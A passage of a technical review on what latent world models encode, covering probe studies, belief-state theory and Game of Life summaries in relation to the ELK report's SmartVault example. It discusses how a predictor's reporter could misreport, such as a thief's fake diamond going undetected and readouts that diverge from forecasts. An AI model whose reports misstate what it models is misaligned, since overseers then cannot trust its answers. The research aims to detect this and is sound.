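The network in the second row received touch readings that reveal stiffness, but neither the original probe nor one with hidden layers could recover stiffness from its activations. Stiffness became readable only when the network was trained to predict touch.

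The R² for stiffness also depended on how heavily the touch loss weighted moments of contact. Tan and colleagues normally gave these moments four times the usual weight, and the R² was then 0.49. It fell to 0.31 with a weight of 1, to 0.10 with a weight of 0.25, and to zero when these moments did not count.

Their explanation is that a squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome, given what the network has encoded. A variable can therefore lower the loss only if it changes that average. Stiffness barely affects where the object goes, so it helps little in predicting images, but it strongly affects the touch readings.

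The pattern was the same under strict low-level prediction, where the networks predicted pixels instead of encodings. The R² for stiffness was 0.57 in a version that received and predicted all the sensor readings, and −0.01 in a version that used only images. Each result comes from one training run.

A lack of capacity does not seem to be the problem, because a network that was also trained directly on the three properties could represent all of them. It reached 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness.

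The reference, however, underestimates how much the images reveal about stiffness. It could not recover stiffness from only images and actions, yet the world model that predicted touch from images alone reached 0.43. The reference network may have failed because it received the object's path, extracted from the images, but not the finger's. A low reference score is therefore weak evidence that the sensors lack the information.

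### Information lost in training

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on recordings of real robots, using the force measured at the robot's wrist. A probe could read the current force on new tasks from an untrained network that received images, pose and force (R² = 0.91). R² fell to −0.16 after the network was trained to predict only image encodings, but was 0.88 when it also had to predict pose and force.

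The 0.88 is not very impressive, because preserving a force that is already in the input is much easier than inferring a hidden property. The fall to below zero matters more, because it shows that training can remove information that random weights would have passed on.

Making force a target was not enough by itself. A network that predicted force from images alone scored −0.21, probably because the small grey images contained too little information about force.

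### Looking further ahead

Tan and colleagues also varied the prediction horizon, using networks that received only images and predicted only encodings. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds. The table gives the R² for the object's position and velocity under a strong spread penalty (λ = 0.1) and a weak one (λ = 0.02):

| What the network predicts | Position, strong penalty | Position, weak penalty | Velocity, weak penalty |
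|---|---|---|---|
| The next step | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| The next step, three times over | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The longer horizon explains only part of the increase from 0.05 to 0.90. With the weak penalty, predicting a single step already made position easy to read. Making three separate predictions of the next step also helped, because it doubled the weight of prediction relative to the penalty, although the result varied widely between training runs. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where the total weight is the same and longer horizons still do better.

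The benefit for velocity is more consistent. It appeared at both penalty strengths, and also when the network received the difference between consecutive frames. Velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the sixteenth.

*Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay*, a study of how the brain represents places, reports that artificial networks developed units tuned to particular locations under every form of predictive training tested. But the networks could simulate journeys offline only if they had recurrent connections, received head direction as input and predicted sequences of several steps. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on several possible futures leads models to distinguish states whose immediate outcomes are identical.

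Many widely used world models still train on predicting one step or a few and make longer forecasts by rollout, according to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026). A variable that acts slowly could be important to those forecasts even though it has little effect on the training loss.

### Position without rotation

LeWorldModel trains only on the next encoding. Maes and colleagues probed it on several simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm picks up a cube and moves it. The scores below are correlations between the probe's estimates and the true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship:

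| Variable | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Hand's position | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Hand's rotation | 0.124 | 0.213 |
| Cube's rotation | 0.062 | 0.164 |
| Speed of the arm's joints | 0.095 | 0.386 |

The low score for speed is partly expected, since the encoder receives one frame at a time. But a single frame does show rotation, and rotation is not always hard to encode. In a task where the network's input showed an agent pushing a T-shaped block, a linear probe recovered the block's angle with a correlation of 0.902, perhaps because the angle of a T changes many pixels and affects how the block responds to a push.

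Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, kept LeWorldModel's design and added the robot's physical state, including the hand's rotation, as a training target. The correlation for the hand's rotation rose from at most 0.11 to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with a nonlinear one. This rise is unsurprising because the rotation was a direct target, but it confirms that the frames contained the rotation and that the encoder had the capacity to represent it. Training LeWorldModel to recover the robot's actions, rather than its physical state, made the gripper's speed easier to read but left the rotation unreadable.

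An extra target can also make other variables harder to read. In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to infer the action from the change between two encodings. In the task with the T-shaped block, the correlation rose from 0.991 to 0.998 for the agent's location but fell from 0.979 to 0.929 for the block's. This fits the new target, since an action always moves the agent but moves the block only on contact. But they also removed the spread penalty, so the target may not be the only cause.

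When a later study retrained LeWorldModel for 50 passes through the data instead of 10, a linear probe read the cube's position with a correlation of only 0.765, compared with 0.997 in the original study. For PLDM, another latent world model, the correlation for the cube's rotation rose from 0.061 in the original study to 0.742 in the later one. The set of readable variables can therefore change a lot with training details unrelated to the task.

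### Forecasts that ignore readable variables

Tan and colleagues tested whether forecasts depend on a property using the ratio described earlier, here called S. S is 1 when the forecasts depend on the property as strongly as the true outcomes do. Suppose an object starts gliding at 0.6 units per second. In the next 16 steps it travels about 0.33 units if its drag is 1, and 0.18 units if its drag is 3. A network that predicts 0.30 and 0.15 is wrong both times, but its forecasts differ by the right amount, so S is about 1. A network that predicts 0.25 for both has an S of zero.

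For glides, the network that received and predicted every sensor reading had an S of 1.04. Its forecasts therefore depended on drag almost exactly as they should, though they were too short on average. In the earlier table, however, the R² for reading drag from this network was only 0.12.

The 0.12 comes from stretches with contact, which exaggerates the contrast between these two figures. On pure glides the probe did much better, though still well below the reference of 0.99. The network may also not need a separate variable for drag, because it can extrapolate from an object's recent slowing.

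Another test supports this. Its networks also received the object's position and velocity. The finger held the object until the moment of the forecast and then let go, so the network had no recent glide to extrapolate. S was only 0.07, compared with 0.55 for a network given the true drag.

The opposite mismatch appeared when Tan and colleagues added targets designed to make each property readable. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which equals −4γ times the length of a step. The table shows the effect of the added targets on both readout and forecasts:

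| Property | Readout (R²), before and after | S, before and after | S when told the true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10, 0.48 | 0.05, 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | 0.67, 0.83 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | 0.06, 0.41 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.55 |

Mass and drag became much easier to read, but the forecasts still depended on them far less than they should have. On pure glides, the probe read drag almost perfectly, yet the network predicted that objects with more drag would slide further. A reporter attached to this network could therefore give the correct drag even though the forecast had its effect backwards.

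Tan and colleagues then froze most of the network and retrained only the part that makes the forecast. When this part learned to predict future encodings, S for mass was 0.18. When it learned to predict the difference between pushing the object and leaving it alone, S rose to 0.60. Supplying the true mass to the first version raised S only to 0.45, so the forecasting part's training target strongly affected whether the network used what it had encoded.

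The new target also cut the error in the predicted effect of a push from 0.34 to 0.19, where 1 is the error from predicting no effect. But the error fell just as far in a network that hardly encoded mass and had an S of only 0.06. Most of the gain in accuracy must have come from something other than mass, so better forecasts are poor evidence that a network has started to use a particular variable.

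### Whether encoding and prediction commute

Probes and the ratio S test one variable at a time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a condition for the model as a whole. Let s be the true state, f the true rule for how it changes, r(s) the encoding of a state and f̂ the learned transition function. The condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

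Encoding a state with r and then predicting with f̂ must give the same result as letting the world change under f and then encoding with r. In the Game of Life, for instance, r could give a glider's position, f could run the rules for four steps (there is no action here), and f̂ could add one to each coordinate. For a glider at (4, 10), both routes give (5, 11), as long as the glider doesn't hit anything.

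Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it also gives every state a different encoding. The glider's position fails this second condition because many different grids have a glider at (4, 10). A network that kept only a perfect summary would therefore count as unfaithful. Their definition requires a complete copy of the state, so it suits small control tasks but is a poor test of whether a network has formed good summaries.

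Latent rollout consistency measures the first condition. The model rolls out H steps from one encoding, and the score is the R² between the result and the encoding of what actually happened, with 100% being perfect. A collapsed model could also score well, so a separate test measures how accurately probes can recover the state.

They tested three families of model on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also train on reward, a score for how well the system performs the task. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations as well. LeWorldModel does neither. These are the consistency scores for the pole and cart:

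| Model | Trained on reward | True state as input, 10 steps | True state as input, 30 steps | Images as input, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | 95.2% | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 97.4% | 83.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWorldModel | No | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. That conclusion is too strong for LeWorldModel with the true state as input, which scored 99.9% at 30 steps and earned a high reward of 757. With images as input, it still scored 96.7% at ten steps, but its reward fell to 151, possibly because swinging the pole up takes much longer than ten steps. The models therefore failed mainly at learning from images.

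Task success was an even less reliable sign of consistency in the models trained on reward. One version of TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865, but its consistency at 30 steps was only 5%. A system trained on reward can learn which actions work without learning to make accurate long forecasts, so DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are weak evidence about what low-level prediction alone produces.

Much of the difficulty came from velocity. Probe error, as a percentage of the error of a control trained on shuffled labels, was 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Adding the true velocities to the images raised TD-MPC2's consistency at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWorldModel's from 96.7% to 99.6%, but it did not help DreamerV3.

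The form of the input mattered even when no information was missing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through one to three layers of fully reversible scrambling. LeWorldModel still controlled the pole after one layer, but not after two or three.

Control can still be good when consistency is low. Adding noise only to the encoding, while planning with the true simulator, made consistency collapse, but reward could stay high. Adding noise to the simulator's transitions instead lowered the reward, even though probes still read the state perfectly. Probes cannot detect a bad transition rule because they measure only the encoding.

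### When training favours a variable

A variable is most likely to become readable when it affects the values the network must predict, within the prediction horizon and in the situations that training covers. The network must also be able to learn to extract the variable from the input. As the reward-trained models illustrate, a network can meet a target tied to one task without an accurate model of everything else.

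These conditions apply to summary variables as well as hidden ones. In LeWorldModel, the cube's position and rotation are both functions of the same pixels, and people would consider both to be basic facts about it, but only the position was easy to read.

This suggests that training the SmartVault's predictor on ordinary footage may do little to make it encode a theft. If a thief leaves a perfect fake and the training footage never shows a difference, a variable that tracks the real diamond does not reduce the loss. Such a variable would help predict footage from much later, when a jeweller tests the stone. It might also help predict the readings of a scale under the pedestal, if the fake weighs less, but the touch experiments suggest that training the model to predict those readings would be far more effective than adding them as an input.

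## Why a predictor might replace fine detail with summaries

A complete grid already contains all the information in a summary variable such as a glider or a cyclone. The summary can therefore help only a predictor that lacks something, such as part of the grid or the computing power to use all of it. Theories of prediction cover both cases, but they support summaries less strongly than one might expect.

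### Keeping only what affects the future

Computational mechanics, a field that began with the study of chaotic systems, gives an exact account of what a perfect predictor has to remember. It sorts possible pasts into groups called causal states. In the definition that Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use in *Software in the natural world*, two pasts x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

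P(future | x) = P(future | x′)

for every possible future. Any coarser grouping would lose some ability to predict.

In Othello games with random legal moves, the causal state consists only of the board and whose turn it is, regardless of which moves led to them. In games between people, it also includes whatever can be inferred about the players from their moves, which fits Karvonen's finding that a chess network encodes the players' skill.

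When some of the world is hidden, a predictor may be unsure what state it is in. It then needs a belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts listening partway through does not know where the source is in its cycle. After each digit x, the belief η changes to

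η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and emitting x. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the first digit heard is a 0. It could be the fixed 0, which has a probability of 1/3, or a random digit that came out as 0, which has a probability of 1/6. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the listener should give a probability of 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next. The table continues the calculation:

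| Digits heard | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Next digit is 1 | Digit after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The sequences "1, 0" and "0, 1" lead to the same best prediction for the next digit but very different best predictions for the digit after that. A network that carries a single state forward has to distinguish the two cases, or it will predict badly one step later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this argument does not apply directly to transformers, because a transformer can look back at the earlier digits.

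Researchers tested small transformers, including one trained on Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about Mess3's hidden state form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear probe recovered the same fractal from the transformer's last layer. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe's outputs all fell at the centre. However, in Mess3 the probabilities of the next symbol almost determine the belief, so a network that predicts well can hardly avoid encoding it.

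A stronger result came from a data source that emits two random digits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between beliefs in the transformer's activations matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they matched the differences in next-digit predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information about the more distant future, even though it predicted only one digit at a time. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the probe had to use all the layers together.

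These sources had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not edit the beliefs to see whether the predictions changed. The encoding also did not have to be linear, because someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the task with the matching digits without a linear encoding.

### Why optimal prediction does not require gliders

Belief states help explain why networks infer hidden state variables, but they give little reason to expect summaries. When the whole Life grid is visible, a perfect predictor of every cell can discard very little, because two grids share a causal state only if they become the same grid at the next step. An empty grid and a grid with one live cell share a causal state because the lone cell dies. A glider and the same glider one square to the right do not, because their next grids differ.

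If most of the grid is hidden, the belief state assigns a probability to every possible grid, much like the internal state of the Game of Life predictor in the ELK report. The report's thought experiment thus describes a textbook ideal. An optimal predictor can merge beliefs that imply the same future observations, but the theory doesn't require it to divide the grid into objects.

A full belief about even a small Life grid is far too large for a real network. A patch of 10 by 10 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so the belief would contain about 10³⁰ probabilities. Shai and colleagues expect that transformers trained on board games or language must compress their beliefs, and they consider it an important open question what the transformers keep and discard. Describing a Life grid in terms of gliders would be a natural way to compress a belief about it, because "there is probably a glider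 near here, moving right and down" replaces an enormous list of grids.

But even good compression can produce variables that people don't recognise. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how to simplify the simulated worlds in which developers might test AI agents. A test world for a simple robot needs only the things that affect what the robot senses after each action, not the quantum state of the whole planet. The paper shows a trade-off between making such a world model efficient and making it interpretable. One of its methods saves memory by allowing "probabilities" that are not true probabilities, which makes the model's internal states harder to interpret. A network under pressure to save space might therefore form summaries that are useful for prediction but hard for people to understand.

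### The cost of simulating every cell

Even with the whole grid in view, a predictor may not have enough computing power to use it. To find the state of one cell 100 steps from now, a simulator needs the 3 by 3 square around it at step 99, the 5 by 5 square at step 98, and so on back to a square of 201 by 201 cells at the start. The number of cell updates is

1² + 3² + 5² + … + 199² = 1,333,300

If that area contains only a glider, the predictor can find the answer much faster. After 100 steps, the glider will be 25 squares further along its diagonal and at the same stage of its cycle. A glider at (4, 10) will be at (29, 35), and the predictor only has to check whether one of the glider's five cells falls on the cell in question.

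This comparison overstates the shortcut's advantage. The predictor still has to find the glider and check that nothing else is nearby, which means examining up to 40,401 cells. A simulator that predicts the whole grid can also reuse each update in computing many later cells, so on a large grid it needs only about 100 updates per predicted cell.

The larger problem, which also affects Othello-GPT in long games, is that the steps have to happen in order and a network has a fixed number of layers. In the design that Springer and Kenyon used, simulating n steps takes 2n + 1 layers, so 100 steps would take 201. A network with 20 layers could not follow this procedure. In principle it could make up for the missing layers by storing answers, but the number of cases grows very quickly. One step depends on 9 cells, which have 512 arrangements. Two steps depend on 25 cells, which have about 34 million,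 and 100 steps depend on 40,401 cells.

A network could find a glider, move it and draw it in its new place in just a few layers, as long as information can travel 25 squares in those layers. If every layer has only a 3 by 3 window, information moves one square per layer, so even 20 layers are too few. This shortcut therefore requires larger windows or long-distance connections, such as a transformer's attention or the long edges in GraphCast's mesh.

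No shortcut works for every grid. Some patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation a computer can. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, discuss systems called computationally irreducible, in which finding the state after a million steps takes about as much work as running every step. (A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, like Life, that changes by a local rule.) A shallow network trained to predict far ahead would therefore get some grids wrong. It could lower its loss most by learning shortcuts for common grids. In sparse grids, those shortcuts might well involve gliders. In crowded grids, gliders soon hit something, so the average density of live cells might be more useful.

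### When a glider variable gains nothing

The argument reverses if the network sees the whole grid and predicts one step. Let y be a cell's next state, N the nine cells in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, and G any fact about gliders. The neighbourhood determines y completely, so

I(y, G | N) = 0

which means that G provides no further information about y once N is known. A glider variable cannot lower the loss below what the neighbourhood already allows, and it would take up capacity that the network could use for something else.

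A network trained to predict one step can simulate cell by cell even over a long rollout, because running it 100 times in a row performs 100 times as many layers of computation as a single step. Its training never required it to do anything else. A network that must predict far ahead in a single pass lacks this extra computation, which is one reason to expect it to form different variables. This is consistent with the measured effects of longer horizons on latent world models.

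Hiding some of the cells could make gliders useful again, even for predicting one step ahead. Suppose a network receives eight of the nine cells in a window, and they match a glider. If gliders are much more common in the data than the other pattern that fits those eight cells, the network can usually predict the ninth. Video networks that fill in missing patches and networks that remove noise have a similar task. But the gain depends on how often the object appears in the training data, so rare objects would do little to lower the loss.

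### When a summary can predict itself

A shortcut such as moving the glider works only if the summary's future depends on its own present and not on the details it leaves out. Israeli and Goldenfeld express this as a condition on three functions. Let f be the rule for one fine-grained step, P the function that turns a fine-grained state a into a summary, and g a rule for the summary. The summary predicts itself over T steps if

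P(fᵀ(a)) = g(P(a))

for every state a, so it makes no difference whether one summarises before or after running the steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's condition for latent world models has the same form, except that here P is meant to lose information.

One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's examples is a simple traffic model. The road is a row of cells, each either empty or holding a car, and a car moves one cell to the right at each step if that cell is empty. A summary of the model divides the road into pairs of cells and gives only the number of cars in each pair. The number in a pair two steps later depends only on the current numbers in that pair and its neighbours. For instance, if a pair holds one car and the pairs on both sides are empty, the car leaves within two steps, whichever of the two cells it started in. The summary shows traffic jams and free-flowing traffic but not each car's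 exact position.

Most summaries fail the condition. A simple candidate in the Game of Life is the number of live cells in a 3 by 3 square. These squares all contain three, and everything around them is dead:

```
 Row          Corner       Spread
 . . .        # # .        # . #
 # # #        # . .        . . .
 . . .        . . .        . # .
```

 Next: 3      Next: 4      Next: 1
```

A rule that received only the number three would have to give one answer, but the correct answer could be three, four or one, depending on the underlying state. For a summary to work, any two states that have the same summary must continue to have the same summary as they change. Even when each pair of black and white cells is summarised by one of two values, four choices must satisfy 128 constraints. When Israeli and Goldenfeld tried random rules with four colours, about one in 16 million had a summary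 of this kind that worked.

Simple local rules did far better. Israeli and Goldenfeld found working summaries for 240 of the 256 simplest rules for a row of black and white cells, though the summaries often used larger blocks or more colours. They think this is because a large block's behaviour, however complicated it looks, still comes from a very short rule. They also suggest that almost every cellular automaton has a working summary at a large enough scale.

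A summary can be perfectly predictable from its own earlier values and still be useless. One example is a summary that always has the same value. Another is a summary that marks a pattern which can appear only in the starting row, since the pattern is absent from every later row. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary of this second kind for rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation. Their summary leaves out everything interesting about the rule.

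### What remains of a glider at a distance

Gliders are much better summaries than a count of live cells. Balduzzi (2011), in *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information*, measured how much one 3 by 3 patch of a Life grid can affect another some distance away, after the time a glider would take to travel between them. The rest of the grid started blank. As the distance grew, more of the first patch's 512 possible states had the same effect on the second patch, until only five cases remained. Four were the stages of a glider, and the fifth covered every state from which nothing reached the second patch.

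The clearest formal argument for a glider variable is that, from far away, all that matters about the patch is whether it contains a glider and, if so, which of four stages the glider is in. Recording these five cases takes about 2.3 bits, compared with 9 bits for the nine individual cells. However, the distances and delays were chosen to suit gliders, and the blank grid ruled out collisions. Larger objects would add more cases.

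Balduzzi also used a measure called effective information, which is high when few inputs could have caused an output. For a deterministic rule it is

log₂(possible inputs / inputs that lead to this output)

Of the 512 possible neighbourhoods of a cell in Life, 140 lead to a live cell and 372 to a dead one, so a live cell has an effective information of 1.87 bits and a dead cell 0.46. Balduzzi fixed a glider in one patch and calculated this measure for possible source patches 20 steps earlier. It was highest exactly where the glider would have been, so it can be used to find a glider's path without knowing the path in advance. Most other ways of grouping cells described the grid's behaviour badly.

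*Reconciling emergences* (2020) tested what happens when travelling patterns, such as gliders, meet. It placed two known patterns facing each other on a 15 by 15 grid, ran the rules for 1,000 steps and compared the types of pattern before and after. The types scored 0.58 on a criterion for emergence, which any score above zero meets. This criterion compares the types with cells taken one at a time. All the cells together would predict the outcome perfectly, because the rules involve no chance. The result therefore supports gliders as a convenient description of the cells, not as something additional to them.

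### A perfect summary can be useless for prediction

Few natural systems are as tidy as a glider in empty space. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues give a version of the condition for systems with chance in them. A summary Z of a detailed process X is informationally closed if

I(past of Z, future of Z) = I(past of X, future of Z)

so that knowing the details would not improve predictions of the summary. One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, chance selects one of the n molecules, and it changes chambers with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, the probability that one leaves it is qz/n, and the probability that one enters is q(n − z)/n. With 40 molecules, 10 of them on the left and q = 0.5, these come to 0.125 and 0.375. It makes no difference which 10 molecules are on the left, so the count is informationally closed. If some molecules moved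 more readily than others, it would matter, and the count would no longer be enough.

Suppose a network has to predict where each molecule will be. Molecule 7 changes chambers with probability q/n at every step, wherever the others are. Given molecule 7's present chamber, the count adds no information about where it will be next, so using the count cannot lower the loss. The count predicts its own future as well as anything could, but training on fine detail does not reward a network for forming it.

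For low-level prediction, a useful summary also has to help predict the details. A glider does this unusually well, since its position and stage determine every cell in an otherwise empty grid. A cyclone does it less well, because although its position and strength help predict the winds nearby, its path also depends on winds far outside the storm. A cyclone variable is therefore more useful to a weather network than the count is to a network tracking molecules, but the weather network has less reason to rely on that variable alone.

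### Networks trained on cellular automata

Networks trained on the Game of Life or a similar rule are the natural place to test these arguments. Gilpin (2020), in *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, trained 2,560 networks on randomly chosen rules. In each network, the first layer took 3 by 3 windows as input, and eleven further layers processed every position separately. All the networks learned their rules perfectly.

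Gilpin then recorded which units were active for each of the 512 possible neighbourhoods. In the early layers, almost every neighbourhood produced its own pattern of activity. In later layers, several neighbourhoods often produced the same pattern, especially when the rule was simple. The networks were therefore summarising, but only within a single neighbourhood and in a way that suited the one-step task. Taken to its limit in Life, this process would leave two groups of neighbourhoods, those that lead to a live cell and those that lead to a dead one. The neighbourhood at the centre of the glider drawn earlier would then be in the same group as an empty neighbourhood.

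Gilpin also tested a network on pictures of a glider at different points during its training on the Game of Life, to show how its predictions improved, but did not look for a variable that represents the glider.

Springer and Kenyon trained networks to predict up to five steps ahead, but they added layers for every extra step, so each network had enough layers to simulate the grid directly. A glider moves little more than one square in five steps, so recognising it would have saved hardly any work. Springer and Kenyon also counted a network as successful only if it predicted every cell correctly, so their results do not show whether the unsuccessful networks had found useful shortcuts.

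Springer and Kenyon found that training can fail to produce an exact cell-by-cell simulation even when the network is large enough to perform one. None of the smallest networks learned to predict two or more steps. For two steps, networks had to be at least four times the minimum width to succeed more than half the time. For three to five steps, even the widest networks tested, at 24 times the minimum, did not reach that success rate.

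At least for one step, much of the difficulty came from a mismatch between the network and the rule. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, replaced the usual ReLU function with a quadratic curve whose shape the network could adjust. All 128 of their smallest networks then learned the rule, with as few as 29 adjustable numbers. None of the 16 smallest networks with ReLU did. A quadratic curve suits Life because a cell is alive at the next step only if its number of live neighbours is neither too low nor too high. With n live neighbours and c for the cell's own state, one formula that works is

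0.6 − (n + 0.5c − 3)²

which is positive when the cell will be alive and negative when it will be dead. A dead cell with three live neighbours gives 0.6, a live cell with two gives 0.35, and a dead cell with two gives −0.4.

Ahmed and Davis trained their networks on random grids but included gliders in the grids they used to check them, and the successful networks predicted all of them correctly. These networks pass on only two numbers from the 3 by 3 window at each position, so they have little capacity to represent a glider variable. They are probably the closest of any trained networks to a pure micro-level simulator, though Ahmed and Davis did not probe them for gliders either.

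No published study appears to have trained a network to predict the Game of Life and then looked for gliders inside it. With little compute, researchers could train 20-layer networks with long-distance connections on sparse grids, some to predict one step and others to predict 100, and apply the same limited probe to each network and to the raw grid. If the computation argument is right, gliders should become easier to read in the networks that predict 100 steps, and changing a glider's encoded position should move its predicted cells. The same result in the one-step networks would be more surprising, because their task doesn't reward it.

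The closest work is *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023), which trained a network called NIS+ on data that included the Game of Life. NIS+ learns a summary of the data and a rule for how the summary changes, while keeping its errors on the fine detail below a set limit. But its training also rewards a summary whose rule has high effective information, the quantity that Balduzzi used to locate gliders. If NIS+ found a glider, this would show that a network can learn such a variable when training rewards it, but not whether predicting cells alone is enough.

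## Whether a learned predictor could be a pure micro-level simulator

The ELK report describes a Game of Life predictor that tracks only cells, but says real predictors probably won't resemble it. Experiments have only partly settled whether one could, because most of the networks researchers have examined had an easier task than the Life predictor, which has to infer the whole grid from a few totals.

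### Atoms or a mess

Christiano and colleagues describe several ways in which a predictor's concepts could fail to match people's. The predictor might work at a lower level, representing only atoms and empty space while people think about solid objects and liquids. They consider this not very likely, but a useful mental picture and a good source of simple examples. The predictor might also work at a higher level than people do, for instance by making long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without referring to what any individual believes or wants.

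They worry most about a mismatch in which the network's model has no clear level. A network might mix its habits of reasoning with its information about the world, or it might rely on many correlations that capture real regularities but don't divide into parts and wholes. They cite large language models, in which researchers could recognise some of the structure but not much of the rest.

They expect atoms to be the easier case. If a predictor did simulate atoms, scientists could work out how its atoms make up familiar objects, and a suitable penalty on the reporter would probably pick out the right translation. They compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover such code, but if they were given it and could watch it run, they might match its parts to everyday things within a few years.

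This conflicts less than it seems to with the report's appendix, which shows only that plain penalties on length or running time can favour the wrong reporter when objects are large enough. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the physical world has limited complexity, so the gap between the predictor's level and ours couldn't grow forever.

The findings lend some support to the worry about messiness. Othello-GPT computes its board with a messy set of rules of thumb, although it represents the resulting board cleanly enough for a simple reporter to read. The bigger limitation is that researchers nearly always looked for variables they already had in mind. A probe for speed or direction can't reveal a concept that people lack, so these successes are little evidence of how much of each network is alien to us.

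### Why an unlikely predictor still counts

Christiano and colleagues have several reasons for letting a single unlikely predictor rule out a training method. One is that a method which works on systems about as capable as people might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. Another is that they can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

They also think it would be strange for a method to work on realistic, messy predictors but fail on a tidy one. Nothing about a tidy predictor forces a reporter to give misleading answers, so failing on one suggests that the method's other successes were partly luck.

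This last argument is weaker than the others. A method could succeed on real networks because they encode objects in a form a simple reporter can read. It would fail on the Life predictor because that predictor has no such encoding, and we would learn nothing new from that failure. The important question is then whether networks will keep forming these variables as they become more capable. The experiments can't settle this, because many of them used small networks, and even the large networks were mostly studied on simple scenes and games.

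Messiness might also raise the size at which a method fails without preventing the failure. In a deliberately crude example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works on tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) might work on messy ones with up to a trillion, because most of a messy predictor's parameters don't describe one unified model.

### What the sensors leave out

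The Life predictor receives one count per step for each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. A count between zero and a million carries at most about 20 bits, while specifying the state of every cell in the block takes a million bits. Identifying the block's starting state would therefore take at least 50,000 counts.

The predictor doesn't have to identify them, because it keeps a probability for every history that fits. But it still has to find those histories, which is very hard. Suppose it tries random grids in which each cell has a 10% chance of being alive. The total is usually within a few hundred of 100,000, and even the most likely exact total comes up in only about one grid in 750. If each later count were equally hard to match, finding a single history that fits ten counts would take more than 10²⁸ tries. Faster searches exist, but the obvious one is to work out which larger patterns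 could have produced the counts, and that already relies on summaries.

The model in the Alignment Research Center's sensor example avoids this problem because it only has to generate realistic readings, so it can use any random grid. A SmartVault predictor has to continue a particular video, and most of the atoms in the room are hidden inside or behind objects. GraphCast also avoids the problem, because the records it learns from already combine scattered observations into a complete grid.

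Exact simulation also requires far too much memory. A full probability distribution over the states of even a modest patch of Game of Life cells is larger than any network could store, and a room contains vastly more atoms than the patch has cells.

### Objects in the starting state

A predictor that simulates atoms needs a starting state as well as the laws of physics. Those laws don't determine whether a room contains people, and atoms scattered at random would not form a person. The predictor therefore needs a distribution over starting states in which people, pedestals and diamonds are common.

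The Game of Life shows how much this distribution has to contain. If 10% of cells are alive at random, the probability that five particular cells are all alive is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Small gliders, which have five live cells, therefore turn up by chance. For a spaceship with 10,000 live cells, the probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If such spaceships were common in the predictor's world, the predictor would have to store their pattern or a process that builds them. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about strawberries. To describe the world reasonably, even a model based on detailed physics has to include the fact that supermarkets contain things that are red, have seeds and taste a certain way, all at once.

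This is good evidence that a capable predictor has information about objects somewhere in its weights, but much weaker evidence that its activations continue to represent objects as the prediction runs. A program could load a stored spaceship into a grid and then update the cells, with no further record that a spaceship was there. The stored information might also consist of correlations among atoms, with no part that corresponds neatly to one object.

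Christiano and colleagues consider whether the starting state could help select an honest reporter. A direct translator contains information about how the predictor encodes each human concept, so training could reward a reporter for making the predictor shorter to describe. But a predictor built on simple laws may already have a very short description, which a reporter could do little to shorten. A complicated starting state would make the description longer, so a reporter could shorten it more.

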